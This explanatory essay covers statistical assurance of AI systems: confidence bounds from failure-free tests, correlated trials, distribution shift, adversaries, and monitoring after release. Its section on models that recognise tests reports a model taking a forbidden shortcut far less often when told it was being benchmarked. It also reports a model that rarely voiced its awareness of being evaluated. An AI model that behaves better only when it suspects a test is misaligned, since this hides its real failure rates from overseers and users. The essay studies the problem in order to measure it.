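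A learned component is harder to assure in this way because nobody writes its behaviour down as requirements and code. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, developed a framework called "learning assurance" in a joint study with a Swiss start-up. The framework is meant to extend control of the development process to the choice of data, the training and the verification of the trained model. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets out the agency's approach.

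In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2), and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. The framework does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. This limited scope makes sense because the model does not have to reach 10⁻⁹ by itself when a person can catch some of the errors.

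### Trials that are not independent

In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent trials, and many AI tests have fewer of these than they seem to. Suppose the company tests its refund agent on 50 requests, 20 times each, and sees no failures. If the agent always behaves the same way on the same request, the test has only 50 independent trials instead of 1,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

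Most cases lie between these extremes. If m is the number of repeats and ρ the correlation between results on the same request, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the company's 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 95 independent runs, so the bound is roughly 3%. *evalci* includes calculations that account for such clusters. Miller adapted these calculations to language model tests in 2024.

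*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' own reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be put directly into a formula that assumes independent trials. The study used one early document per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

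Repeated attempts are still useful for measuring consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form families of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when answers had to be correct across repeated tries and related versions. Yet these models solved every family at least once, so they were capable of solving them but did not do so consistently.

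These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only starting prompts on which at least one of five models had already failed. They may also soon be out of date. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. But the gap still matters to anyone who automates a task. A shop, for example, needs its agent to handle each refund correctly the first time, because an agent that succeeds on a second attempt may already have paid the wrong amount.

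### Use that differs from the test

Kaur lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test. The test must have enough trials, its inputs must represent those the system receives in use, and good results must extend to questions the test didn't include. Running more trials helps meet only the first condition.

Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of simple refunds and 5% of refunds that involve two currencies. In a test where 5% of requests involve two currencies, the overall failure rate is about 0.35%. At a shop near a border, where 30% of requests involve two currencies, it is about 1.6%. A larger test with the original mixture would measure the 0.35% more precisely, but it would not reveal the shop's higher failure rate.

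Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in formatting. A test that uses one format may therefore show only how the model responds to that format.

A failure rate also treats all failures alike. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that rounds 1% of a shop's refunds incorrectly could have a higher failure rate than one that occasionally empties the shop's account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates safety from consistency, robustness and predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail).

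A test result also applies only to the version that the company tested. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, because dividing them would leave too little data for each. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a single release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo therefore assesses each new release separately before deployment and uses the combined crash record to check whether that process works. A change control plan of the kind the FDA approves for medical devices can specify the next test, but the old result still does not apply to the new model.

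### Attackers and models that recognise a test

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the agent's true failure rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts with randomly drawn inputs has a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who chooses inputs and learns from each failed attempt will usually need fewer attempts.

Kaur shows why skilled attacks also make better tests. If a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence. But if the procedure breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety. These rates are illustrative, and testers rarely know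 the real ones. The calculation supports adaptive evaluation, provided testers also try their methods on models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

Some models may behave differently because they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model the institute tested before release often considered whether it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will understate how often it fails in use.

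*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), suggests how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. In a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

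Suppose a model fails 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure a failure rate of about 12%, while users would see 34% if the model never suspected they were testing it. More trials would only narrow the confidence interval around 12%. Reading the model's answers might not expose the problem either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions.

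A model that behaves better when it detects a test will not necessarily behave worse in real use, because it might misclassify real work as a test. But a buyer cannot rely on that error, and it may disappear in the next version.

### Larger, secret and outside tests

The simplest remedy is a larger test, but the company needs ten times as many clean trials to reduce the upper bound tenfold. Kaur calculates that if a harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds that a model has that rate instead of half that rate. For harms this rare, a regulator should ask for other evidence instead of a larger test.

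*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines testing with mathematical proofs that a program is correct on some of its inputs, which can reduce the number of test runs needed. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If proofs cover all but a thousandth of expected inputs, about three million such runs on the remainder are enough. Like other formal verification, the method is rarely practical for large models.

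Keeping questions secret, as Kelly and colleagues did with about 80% of their prompts, prevents developers from tuning their models to those questions. But it does not make the questions representative of real use, and a model may still recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

Outside testers can set and mark tests independently of the company, but they need access to its models. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express, October 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest models under voluntary agreements with developers. A month earlier, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. A regulator that relies on outside testing needs a legal right of access, because testing that a developer or another government can stop is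 a weak basis for regulation.

### Evidence from use

Monitoring after release provides the large numbers of trials and realistic inputs that tests lack most. Releasing the system gradually limits the harm to users during this monitoring. The company could let its agent handle 1,000 refunds while staff check each one, then 10,000, then 100,000, and stop if failures exceed a limit set in advance. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of completing the first stage without a failure, but would fail about ten times in the second.

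This works only if somebody notices the failures. If the company learns of a fraction d of them, then n uses without a report give an upper bound of about

3 / (n × d).

If a company processes 100,000 refunds with a system that would detect every wrong payment, and it finds none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003% at 95% confidence. If the company relies on customer reports instead, and customers report only one wrong payment in ten, the bound rises to 0.03%. Customers who receive too much money may never report it, so the company should also check a random sample of payments.

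Incident reports have the same weakness and are hard to interpret without a count of total use, an objection Consumer Reports raised about US crash data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers, explains that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Requiring companies to report mileage would cost little and make the existing crash reports far more useful. The equivalent for AI agents would be the number of tasks completed, by version and type of task.

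Monitoring is least useful for failures so severe that even one is unacceptable, because the first could cause the harm that monitoring was meant to prevent.

### Claims with conditions and intervals

A company can also make a more precise claim. "0% failures" means little by itself, because *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* points out that a reported 0% without a number of trials or a rounding rule may not even mean zero failures. The refund company might instead write:

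"Version 4.2 paid the wrong amount on 2 of 3,000 requests, drawn at random from June's customers, with one attempt at each. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.21%. The test included no deliberate attacks, and the result does not apply after retraining."

A shop could compare these conditions with its own customers and decide whether 0.21% is low enough. Another tester could repeat the test and challenge the figure.

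Most AI rules don't specify an acceptable failure rate, so Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set a maximum failure probability in advance, along with the range of inputs it covers. A statistical tool would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure probability. This would separate the political decision about risk from the technical work of measuring it. But their tool covers random disturbances, not attacks, and assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution after adjustment. That assumption is hardest to check for extreme scores, which determine how often rare failures occur.
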